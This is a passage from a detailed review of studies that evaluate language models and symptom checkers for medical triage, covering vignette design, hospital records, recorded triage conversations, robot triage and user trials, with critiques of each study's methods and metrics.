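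Each cluster became one vignette. A search procedure started from the real case nearest the middle of the cluster and changed that case's answers to move it closer. It then added answers to more questions, as long as the case stayed near the middle. Finally, GPT-4.1 turned the answers into prose. Only 126 of the 514 vignettes describe a real patient unchanged, and the rest are composites.

The main advance is that each vignette has a weight, wᵢ, equal to the number of assessments in its cluster. With the notation used earlier for a vignette score, where f(vᵢ) is the model's answer and rᵢ the reference answer, one can calculate

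S_w = Σᵢ wᵢ a( f(vᵢ), rᵢ ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

so that a common problem counts for more than a rare one. Each sampled assessment stands for about 63 in the full year. If a model under-triaged a vignette with a weight of 65, which was the median cluster size, the error would correspond to roughly 4,100 contacts a year. An unweighted score treats it the same as an error on a case that hardly ever occurs.

To check the vignettes, Seidel and colleagues put the underlying answers back through the triage software. The urgency it recommended had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average urgency in the original cluster. The weighted set also came close to the sample on most kinds of symptom, but not on everything:

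| | Sample | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Aged 14 to 49 | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Aged 9 to 13 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Emergency | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Treatment as soon as possible | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Treatment not required within 24 hours | 14.0% | 7.7% |

These errors follow from using one patient to represent a whole cluster. If 57 of 100 people with a sore throat are female, the vignette will probably describe a woman and give her a weight of 100. Misrepresenting gender may matter little for urgency, since changing the recorded gender altered the software's advice for only three vignettes, all about urinary complaints. It could matter more for a model that treats men and women differently. The process also removes unusual patients, because it picks the most typical case in each cluster.

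The composites can combine answers that rarely occur together, so they may preserve fewer of the natural correlations between cues than Brunswik would have wanted. In a preliminary review, medical experts found contradictory timelines in some vignettes and missing details in others, such as the circumstances of an accident. GPT-4.1 added little to these problems. Three of the researchers compared 50 vignettes with the 761 answers underlying them and found one invented statement and four distorted ones.

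The vignettes also contain only what the triage form records. One describes a two-year-old with a discharging ear and a fever of 38.7 °C. He is "more restless than usual", which must come from a parent, but the parent's own words are left out. The text also gives the reader facts that came out only because the software asked, such as that he can move his chin to his chest and has no blisters around the ear. The search procedure made this problem worse by adding answers, and the finished vignettes contain on average 4.3 more than the typical case in their cluster.

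The set has no independent reference standard yet. Agreement with the triage software shows that a vignette resembles its cluster, but the software's advice may be wrong for the whole cluster. Seidel and colleagues plan to have five medical experts correct and triage the vignettes before releasing them.

### The person who enters the case

A symptom checker usually can't read a vignette, so someone has to play the patient, choose the main complaint and answer the questions that follow. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review, reports that average triage accuracy for symptom checkers ranges from 26% to 88% across published studies. Some of that spread may come from the people entering the vignettes.

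Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, measured how much the people who enter vignettes differ. Groups of three testers without medical training entered 114 vignettes into a symptom checker made by Healthily, the researchers' employer. One group interpreted the vignettes freely. Another received the main complaints already written out. A third received them too, and also had to reject any symptom that the vignette did not mention.

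| Instructions | Kappa for triage advice | All three testers got the same advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free interpretation | 0.51 | 42% |
| Main complaints supplied | 0.66 | 60% |
| Other symptoms restricted too | 0.71 | 64% |

Even under the strictest instructions, the three testers received the same advice for fewer than two thirds of the vignettes. The checker named the right condition in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on who typed them in. When the free testers repeated the task about six months later, each got the same triage advice as before for only 50% to 60% of the vignettes.

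Some of this was carelessness, but some of the vignettes lacked details the checker required. Anyone with a cough had to say whether it was dry or productive, which a real patient would know but the vignettes didn't always specify.

The same difficulty affected a Swedish study of cases that telephone triage had got wrong. Such cases are valuable because they include the mistakes hospitals and helplines most want to avoid. For *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) found 146 reports of such cases from 2010 to 2021 in the national health inspectorate's files. They discarded 77, mainly because they contained too little information, and turned the other 69 into vignettes. Seven doctors then entered every vignette into a symptom checker used in Swedish primary care, for a total of 483 trials.

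The researchers excluded 93 of these trials, or 19%. Thirty-five came from five vignettes that were too vague, such as one about a woman with a cough and a heavy chest. Her urgency depended on how much exertion made her breathless, which the checker asked about but the vignette left out. In the other 58 trials, the doctor had added or left out a symptom. For a vignette about a woman with a painful, swollen arm after an operation, a tester added sudden weakness in the arm, which raised the advice from care within a few hours to immediate care.

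Among the remaining 390 trials, the checker chose the right level in 91% and an equally or more urgent level in 94%. Several features of the study make these figures flattering:

- The researchers examined every answer in a trial only if the triage level was wrong. Trials that reached the right level got a lighter check, so an error of entry was more likely to lead to exclusion when it had spoiled the result.
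- If the 58 trials with entry errors are put back and scored against the original vignettes, accuracy could be anywhere between 79% and 92%, depending on how many of them ended at the right level.
- The reference standard was Sweden's national triage guideline, on which the checker's own rules are based. The test therefore shows mostly how faithfully the software applies its rulebook.
- The researchers left out extremely atypical cases, and 46 of the 64 remaining vignettes called for immediate care. A system that sent everyone to immediate care would have been right for 72% of them and would never have under-triaged anyone.

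Ilicki, who works for the digital triage company Platform24, wrote the study with three colleagues. They acknowledge most of these limits and consider the doctors' trouble in following the vignettes perhaps their most interesting result. That result also shows that medical training doesn't solve the problem.

When a language model receives the whole vignette as text, nobody has to enter the details by hand. But if the model asks questions, a person or another model has to answer as the patient. If the vignette doesn't contain the answer, that person or model has to guess or refuse to answer, and either choice can change the triage level.

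### Rules for better tests

*Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* (Ilicki, 2022), an earlier review of eight publications, listed three ways vignettes can fail to match real use and suggested remedies. The newer vignette sets include only some of these remedies.

| Problem | Ilicki's remedy | In the newer vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic cases or case mix | Real cases in their real mix, with a known final diagnosis | Both the Reddit and the 116117 sets start from real requests for help, but neither has a final diagnosis |
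| Unrealistic wording | Patients' own language | The Reddit set keeps it, while GPT-4.1 wrote the 116117 text |
| No interaction with the patient | Laypeople enter the cases and choose among the recommendations | Both sets consist of fixed text |

Ilicki also points out that realistic cases are often ambiguous, so doctors disagree about them and the reference standard becomes less reliable. Tidy cases are easy to agree on but unlike many real ones. Better sampling cannot remove this trade-off. The Australian training scenarios that Gerdtz selected are tidy.

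*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) gives the most detailed set of rules so far, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). Researchers first define who will use the tool and for what decision, sample cases from that situation, and have two panels of doctors agree on the answers. They try the cases on a few symptom checkers and remove any cases that don't work well as test items. At least two people then enter every case, answering "not sure" where the text gives no information, and the most common advice counts as the result. Researchers report accuracy at each triage level as well as overall. Tools that do well go on to a study with users and then to a clinical trial.

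Most of this is sensible, and reporting each level separately would have immediately revealed the language models' ten-point gain. But some of the rules could hide dangerous errors. SCARF removes any case where success does not correlate with success on the other cases. This would remove a case that the best systems get wrong and a cruder, more cautious system gets right, even though a hospital may need to know about it. SCARF also recommends three levels, with care needed within a day normally counted as non-emergency. A model could then tell someone who needs a doctor tomorrow to make an appointment for next week and still be marked correct.

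The recommended minimum of 45 vignettes is a practical choice, as Kopka and Feufel acknowledge, and it is too small to measure accuracy on emergencies if they appear only as often as they do in real life. At the rate in the Reddit set, a test would need about 1,100 vignettes to include 50 emergencies. It would need fewer vignettes if it deliberately included extra emergencies, measured accuracy at each urgency level, and then weighted the levels by their real shares, using the formula for A above. This gives a realistic overall figure without basing the most important figure, accuracy on emergencies, on only two posts.

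### Cues that the source never recorded

Sampling real cases can correct the mix of cases and, if researchers keep the patient's words, the wording. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with British nurses, shows that how a real case is presented still matters. The researchers took 20 patients from hospital records, half of whom had later died, been resuscitated or moved to intensive or high-dependency care. They repeated five cases to check consistency, for a total of 25. Thirty-four experienced nurses and 63 students judged which patients were at risk of such an outcome, first on paper and about a week later with a computerised manikin beside a monitor.

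The paper and manikin formats gave nurses the same five facts: blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. On paper, the level of consciousness was a written category such as "alert". The manikin spoke or moaned, and the nurses had learned beforehand what each sound meant. Achievement, the correlation between a nurse's judgements and what happened to the patients, averaged 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the manikin.

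The lens model can help to locate the loss. In its usual form, achievement is

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + remainder

where Rₑ is how well the cues predict the outcome, Rₛ is how consistently the nurse applies her own way of weighing them, and G is how closely that weighing matches the one that predicts best. Rₑ was the same in both formats because the patients were the same, and the nurses were about equally consistent. G fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The nurses seem to have made slightly worse use of the same facts when they had to take them from a screen and a voice. They always did the paper version first, so familiarity with the cases should have helped them with the manikin, although boredom could have had the opposite effect.

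The manikin couldn't turn pale, and nothing in the records of the patients it represented indicated that it should. The experiment therefore measures what nurses lose when they take in five known facts in a more lifelike form. It can't show how much unrecorded cues would have helped them.

The German data have the same gap. Some patients of the 116117 service came to a contact point in person, where staff could see them, but the software stored only what it was designed to record. If the invented 71-year-old man had been one of them, his vignette could include his black stools, provided a question had brought them up, but it would probably omit that he stopped on the way to the desk.

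This matters little for a chatbot that people use at home by text. A test of a hospital triage aid needs cases from the triage desk. Hospital records can supply them, but they include only the observed cues that a nurse had time to write down.

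## Models tested on hospital records, recorded speech and images

Researchers who test a model on hospital records don't have to invent the patients or decide how many of them are urgent. Scores range from barely better than chance to about as good as agreement between trained nurses. Much of this variation seems to come from what the records contain and who decided the correct triage level. Studies of recorded conversations and camera images give models other kinds of evidence but cover far fewer patients.

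### Records written at triage

HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes an early large test in which Christopher Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco gave a language model 10,000 pairs of emergency visits with different ESI levels. The model picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a physician scored 86%.

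This task was easier than triage. Guessing would be right half the time, and six in ten pairs were at least two levels apart because the researchers balanced the pairs across all ten combinations of levels. The histories also came from physicians' notes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, object to a study of this design because such notes don't exist yet at triage. A later study by a team that includes Williams, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), found lower accuracy in children. GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent child 73% of the time, using notes from 228,104 visits.

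Choosing a level is harder than comparing two patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models chose ESI levels for 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if staff had recorded them. The correct answer was the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned on the day.

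| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician | Average shift towards more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.47 | 59.4% | 0.22 levels |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.40 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.30 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.26 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.26 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.18 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

(The abstract gives DeepSeek and Claude a shared accuracy of 61.7%, which doesn't match the detailed results shown here.)

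DeepSeek and Gemini have the same kappa although DeepSeek chose the physician's level far more often. This is possible because the study used quadratic weights:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients the physician put at level i and the model put at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Gemini's errors must therefore have been mostly small, or at least have kept patients in roughly the right order. A hospital would need both figures, since a one-level error can still make an urgent patient wait.

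The models also had to choose a clinic for each patient. Claude recognised ophthalmology patients very well, with an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1, but it scored only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients. (F1 combines the share of a clinic's patients that a model finds with the share of its choices of that clinic that are right.) An eye complaint is obvious from the text, but recognising shock may require seeing the patient. Nedos and colleagues suspect that missing vital signs and other undocumented cues lowered the models' scores for the shock room.

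Results from other hospitals vary just as widely. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* used records of 16,107 adult walk-in patients in Germany and found weighted kappas from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest came from a prompt that took the model through the triage algorithm step by step. When the researchers repeated the test, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases, which would be a serious problem when deciding the order in which patients are seen.

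A Turkish study shows why a high kappa isn't enough. Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026), in *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, gave ChatGPT the hospital's own triage rules and a line of data for each of 1,960 visits. Weighted kappa was 0.82. Yet ChatGPT put 37% of the patients whom staff had classed as urgent into a non-urgent category. (The paper names ChatGPT 5.2 but dates the tests to before that version's release, so it is unclear which model it tested.)

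### The same model on handbook cases and real patients

Studies differ in too many ways for a vignette score from one to be compared fairly with a record score from another. Lee, Shang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the same basic instruction on case studies from the ESI handbook, records from a Korean hospital and records from a Boston hospital.

| | Handbook cases | Korean records | Boston records |
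|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Correct level | 78.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| Over-triage | 4.5% | 35.2% | 11.4% |
| Under-triage | 16.9% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o therefore scored 79% on vignettes but only 52% to 57% on records. This is the most direct evidence that a good result on tidy cases can overstate how well a model will match staff in a real department. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better on all three sets, but a better model would not necessarily remove every cause of the gap.

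The handbook cases are fuller narratives, whereas the records contain little more than vital signs, a pain score and a brief complaint. The handbook is also public, so some of its cases and answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The labels differ in quality too. The handbook's answers come from the people who wrote its cases, experts reviewed the Korean levels afterwards, and a nurse assigned the Boston levels at the time.

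GPT-4o mostly over-triaged the Korean patients and mostly under-triaged the Boston ones, so whether a model over-triages seems to depend on the hospital as well as the model. The Korean hospitals also use a different scale, and even on the same scale, local habits can move a patient by a level, as the example of routine throat cultures showed.

When the researchers showed GPT-4o 40 similar earlier patients with their triage levels, its accuracy on the Boston records rose from 56.8% to 67.8%. But a much smaller network trained on the same hospital's records did equally well, at 67.9%. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors in clinical judgement probably occurred because it lacked information about how these nurses use the scale.

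Telling the model to reason step by step lowered agreement on the Boston records, although a stepwise prompt had produced the best result in Germany. This may be because the German nurses recorded their triage in structured decision-support software, so a model that followed the algorithm closely would tend to match their decisions. If nurses elsewhere depart from the algorithm, a model that follows it would score lower, even if the nurses were wrong to depart from it.

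### What the record gives away

Hospital records are written by someone who saw the patient, so they can contain cues that this person has already noticed and interpreted. The number of cues depends on the form. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that a triage nurse in the Boston data enters six vital signs, the patient's own pain score and a free-text chief complaint, which leaves little room for observations such as "pale" or "leaning on his daughter". The children's hospital records in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) contain much more, including a free-text triage note, examination findings and, when vital signs were unavailable, a field with other observations. A model may score better on the second kind of record simply because the nurse wrote down more of these cues.

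Missing entries can also reflect what staff thought of a patient's condition. In Thessaloniki, vital signs were missing mainly for patients who clearly weren't urgent, because physicians did not routinely take a full set from them. A missing blood pressure reading therefore suggests that a physician looked at the patient and wasn't worried. A model trained on these records could learn to use that clue, and would then tend to underestimate urgency at a hospital where readings are missing because nurses were too busy to take them.

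The clearest case of leakage is in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026). To supply what records lack, the researchers had GPT-4.1 turn each of 1,000 Boston records, 200 at each ESI level, into a conversation between a triage nurse and a pilgrim at the Hajj. GPT-5.2 then assigned the levels. It was right 41.8% of the time with the record alone and 71.1% with the conversation added. Under-triage of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell from 68.5% to 5.5%.

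The conversations were simulated, so these strong results are less impressive than they would be with real ones. The researchers told GPT-4.1 each patient's correct level and how to portray it. A level 1 patient was to be critically ill and perhaps unconscious, and a level 5 patient was mainly to seek reassurance. Conversations at the two most urgent levels also had to be shorter. The instructions banned GPT-4.1 from naming the level, but the patient's behaviour could still reveal it.

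When Albalawi and colleagues compared 50 conversations with the underlying records, 36% of the clinical information repeated the record and the other 64% rephrased it or put it in context. None of it was new, which undercuts their conclusion that dialogue may reveal warning signs that structured data miss. Rephrasing may have helped GPT-5.2 a little, but the improvement most likely came from conversations that gave away the answer. Anyone who writes a vignette with a triage level already in mind can do the same without noticing.

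### When the model and the nurse disagree

Most of these studies count any difference from the triage level staff assigned as the model's error. But a disagreement can also mean that the text left out something the nurse could see in the patient, or that the nurse was wrong. Halıcı and colleagues are unusually careful about this and call routine triage a comparator instead of a measure of true urgency.

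Suppose the record of the invented 71-year-old man says only "dizzy, two days" and gives his vital signs. A model puts him at level 3. The nurse puts him at level 2 after seeing him stop on the way to the desk and asking about his stools. The nurse is right because the man is bleeding, but few readers could have known that from the record.

Later outcomes can help show whether a nurse or a model was right more often. In an invented example, both sort 1,000 patients into urgent and non-urgent, and a researcher looks up which patients needed intensive care within a day.

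| Who called the patient urgent | Patients | Intensive care within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| Only the nurse | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| Only the model | 100 | 3 (3%) |
| Neither | 650 | 6 (0.9%) |

The nurse and the model agree on 80% of patients, but the outcomes favour the nurse. Patients whom only the nurse called urgent were four times as likely to need intensive care as those whom only the model called urgent. The model also correctly identified three urgent patients whom the nurse had missed, which an ordinary agreement score would count as over-triage.

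To find out why the model missed the other 12, clinicians would have to read the same records without seeing the patients, because outcomes can't show the reason. If the clinicians call eight of the 12 urgent and miss the other four, then the model misjudged eight records that had enough information, and the other four probably lacked what the nurse had seen.

Outcomes also sometimes reflect something other than urgency. The patient with low blood sugar who goes home after treatment was one example. Conversely, a frail man with a broken wrist may stay in hospital because nobody can look after him at home. The level the nurse assigns can also influence the outcome, as it did in the Danish comparison with phlebotomists.

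The choice of standard can change which model performs best. In Thessaloniki, DeepSeek's triage levels agreed most closely with the physicians', but Claude best predicted their admission decisions, identifying about 75% of the patients they admitted and 76% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the admitted patients. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) set out to compare a model's levels with both an expert consensus and severity as defined by outcomes. More studies should use both standards, since a model that does well on only one of them needs further examination.

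### Conversations at the triage desk

A transcript of the triage interview depends less on what the nurse chooses to write down. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, used 1,057 real conversations from three South Korean hospitals. Staff recorded the conversations, and specialists transcribed them. The models read the Korean transcripts, which included vital signs only if someone mentioned them, and chose triage level 3, 4 or 5. The researchers counted level 3 as urgent and levels 4 and 5 as non-urgent.

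| | Correct | Urgent patients identified | Non-urgent patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 90.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.6% | 81.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9% | 11.4% | 66.6% |
| Answering "urgent" every time | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is not in the paper, but follows from the fact that 72% of the patients were at level 3. A program that ignored the conversation and put every patient at level 3 would match Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. Its F1 score would be 0.84, higher than any model achieved. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly used information from the conversations, because it identified most patients in both groups. A second prompt gave three examples and told models to avoid under-triage when unsure. With that prompt, Flash identified 89% of urgent patients but only 33% of non-urgent ones, and its accuracy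 was almost the same. The paper describes the results as accurate triage, which overstates how well most of these models did.

The most useful part of the study is its review of 62 cases in which the three best models agreed with each other but not with the nurse. About a quarter of these shared "errors" came from the nurse's label or from one missing fact. The reviewers attributed four to the nurse. In another 12, a clinic or another hospital had referred the patient, which made the case more urgent but never came up in the conversation. Most of the rest looked like misjudgements by the models, which often called minor injuries urgent when someone mentioned pain or bleeding.

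A transcript omits much of what a recording captures. In one of the Korean conversations, a patient who has passed blood several times says "Not really" when the nurse asks about dizziness. A recording might reveal a firm answer, a long pause or shortness of breath. Slurred speech, a hoarse voice and a groan on sitting down are also lost unless the transcriber notes them. The Korean study and the French one below both had audio, but their models worked from transcripts.

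What the nurse could see also affects the transcript. She won't ask a man whether he is limping if she has watched him limp, so the transcript won't mention it. But if he looks grey, she may ask about dizziness and breathlessness, and a reader can infer from her questions what worried her. A model given the finished conversation benefits from good questions that it didn't have to generate.

The recordings also leave out the most urgent patients, those at triage levels 1 and 2. Hospital staff in Korea asked for consent after triage, and the database excluded these patients because asking them could delay their treatment. The study therefore can't show whether a model would recognise an emergency from speech, and Lee, Jung and colleagues say it applies only to non-critical patients.

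### The Lille recordings

Selection was much more severe in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026), a study at the university hospital in Lille, France. It had usable recordings and data for 657 of 73,236 visits, or 0.9%. Fewer than ten nurses volunteered, and they recorded when it was feasible. The researchers think this probably left out chaotic shifts and patients who could not communicate well or needed immediate treatment. Only four of the 657 visits were at the most urgent level.

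Three senior physicians set the correct triage levels from the transcripts, vital signs and basic patient data, without seeing the patients. The best of three AI systems matched their levels for 90.0% of patients and the nurses for 30.3%, but both figures have serious problems.

The system, which combined a small French language model with a statistical classifier, learned from 526 of the patients. The other 131 were for testing. The paper's learning curves show an accuracy of 100% on the first group and about 50% on the second. Someone who pooled the two groups would get

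(526 × 1.00 + 131 × 0.50) / 657 ≈ 90.0%

which is exactly the headline figure. Lansiaux and colleagues state that they report results for the test patients, but their figure for the two most urgent levels is based on 90 people, which is how many there were in the whole dataset. The 90% therefore seems to consist mostly of patients whose answers the system had memorised. An accuracy of 50% on new patients would be worse than giving everyone the most common level, which would be right for 54%.

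The nurses' 30.3% agreement with the physicians is just as hard to believe. The paper lists the same number of patients at each level for both groups, so assigning the nurses' levels at random would match the physicians' 36% of the time. The paper also reports that the nurses were within one level of the physicians for only half the patients, which leaves about 330 who were further off, but elsewhere it puts that number at 47. A mistake in matching the nurses' levels to the patients seems more likely than nurses who triage worse than chance.

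The study's best system scored 89.3% with transcripts and 90.3% with structured data such as vital signs. If these scores also include memorised patients, the small gap can't show that a transcript is nearly as informative as a set of measurements.

### Taking information away

Researchers can measure how much a piece of information helps a model by removing it from a set of records and testing again. In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) removed laboratory results to simulate a mass casualty incident, where those results would be unavailable. They used language models only to help prepare the data. Conventional statistical models then predicted which patients would go to intensive care within 24 hours or die in hospital.

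The best area under the curve was 0.73 with everything available in the first hour, including blood tests, and 0.79 without the blood tests. Removing information can't improve the best possible prediction, so the apparent gain must come from the way the models learned or from chance. The data covered only 64 patients and 222 visits, with about 67 visits in the test set. In another comparison in the same paper, adding blood tests to vital signs and observations raised the best area from 0.76 to 0.82. The benchmark therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much accuracy is lost when blood tests are left out.

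Both versions also kept the acuity level that the triage nurse assigned, which was among the inputs that most influenced the predictions. A rescuer in the field would not have that level until someone had done the triage. The full Boston database has more than 425,000 visits, so Sebastian and colleagues could get a much firmer answer by repeating the comparison there without the nurse's level.

Lee, Shang and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included incomplete records in their Boston test. This makes the test more realistic, but they don't report accuracy separately for complete and incomplete records, so the effect of the missing information is unknown. Their results across hospitals better support their claim that language models are more robust than older methods. GPT-4o, given similar cases from one Korean hospital to consult, was right for 71.8% of patients at another, compared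 with 48.4% for the small trained network.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* comes closest to measuring how much performance models lose when they read a conversation in stages instead of a completed record. All six models agreed less with the correct triage levels at every stage of a conversation than on completed records. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295 on conversations where three expert clinicians reached 0.887 to 0.929. The clinicians had the same text, so missing information can't explain most of that gap. However, language models wrote most of the study's conversations, and real patients may be harder for clinicians to triage too.

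None of these studies isolates the effect of an observed cue such as gait. A researcher could take triage notes that mention how the patient walked, delete only that phrase, and compare the triage levels the model assigns with and without it. Nurses could rate the same notes. This would measure how much the written phrase affects the triage level, but the phrase is there only because a nurse noticed the gait. The test would not show whether a model could have noticed it on its own.

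### Casualties seen by a camera

A model with access to a camera can detect cues that nobody has described to it. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, built a system for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Drones find casualties after a simulated disaster, and wheeled robots drive up to them, take photographs, record sound and try to measure pulse and breathing. A small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers yes-or-no questions about each casualty. The researchers also tested two other image-based methods.

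| Finding | Vision-language model | Best of the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8% | 50.5% |
| Alertness, judged from the eyes | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Head injury | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| Torso injury | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Arm injury | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Leg injury | 64.2% | 64.2% |

The best method was right about severe bleeding, the finding that matters most in the first minutes, only about half the time. The other scores are hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the share of casualties with each injury. The vision-language model had to be small enough to run on the robot, so a larger one might do considerably better.

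One neural network for measuring pulse from video gave readings that looked reasonable at first, and the team used it in the first year of the competition. Further analysis suggested that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was. Such a method would look fairly accurate on healthy volunteers at rest but would be useless for someone in shock, and a test with few very sick people might never reveal the problem. In the second year the team switched to radar, which worked when people sat still, and had the robot ask casualties not to move. A thermal camera did better at measuring breathing, agreeing with a chest sensor about 90% of the time when the air was clearly warmer or colder than the skin and breath.

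The casualties were manikins and volunteers with make-up wounds. Make-up can imitate a cut, but a healthy volunteer won't have the clammy skin or laboured breathing of someone who has lost a lot of blood. The robots also didn't assess how people walked into a department.

This is very little evidence about images. Hughes and colleagues show that a machine can collect some observed cues without a nurse but still misses important ones on simulated patients. Their results can't show whether a current multimodal model would detect pallor or a new limp in a real patient. To test this, a hospital could film consenting patients as they arrive, have a trained observer note the signs catalogued in Linz, and check first whether the model detects those signs and then whether detecting them improves its triage.

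## Trials in which people use the model's advice

A model can triage a completed record well and still fail to help the person using it, because that person has to supply the facts and then decide what to do with the answer. Testing those two steps requires people to use the model. One large British trial asked participants to act out invented illnesses, and more recent studies have enrolled people with their own symptoms.

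### Ten scenarios and 1,298 users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice.

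The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
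| Names a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions a relevant condition in the chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right level of care, user's choice | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

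The drop from about 95% to under 35% is in how often the illness was named correctly, and the scoring may explain part of it. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so a model that offers several possibilities has an advantage over users, who named 1.33 conditions on average.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them is smaller for triage. The models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average, so many users would have chosen the wrong one even if they had passed on every fact and followed every recommendation. GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 percentage points lower than the model alone, but the difference for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

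### Where the information got lost

Users did not always give the model all the relevant information in their scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though the scenario included all three.

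Users also left out relevant information that the models gave them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of users' answers contained one, so at least half the users who had seen a relevant suggestion didn't include it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

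The models also made mistakes. One put too much weight on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, which had little to do with the case. Another gave someone in Britain the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the two answers as inconsistent, but the model may have been responding to this difference. The first answer was still dangerous, since a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention even without a sudden onset, and the model should have asked how the headache began.

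Replacing the users with a language model did not reproduce these failures. Simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they were either always right or always wrong. Their accuracy on a scenario did little to predict people's accuracy on it. This is a reason to be cautious about the scripted and simulated patients in the conversational tests described earlier.

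All the participants were acting out scenarios that described what they felt, so they did not have to notice a symptom, judge how bad it was or remember when it started. They also weren't frightened or in pain. The trial therefore tests how people and chatbots exchange facts that someone has already put into words, and provides no evidence about observed cues. Its percentages also depend on the ten scenarios and three 2024 models it used. Much stronger models now exist, but a stronger model helps these users only if it also gets the facts from them and gives clear advice.

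### People with symptoms of their own

A study in the Fitbit app suggests that a chatbot can get some of the missing facts by asking for them. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses, using either standard medical questions or questions the chatbot chose.

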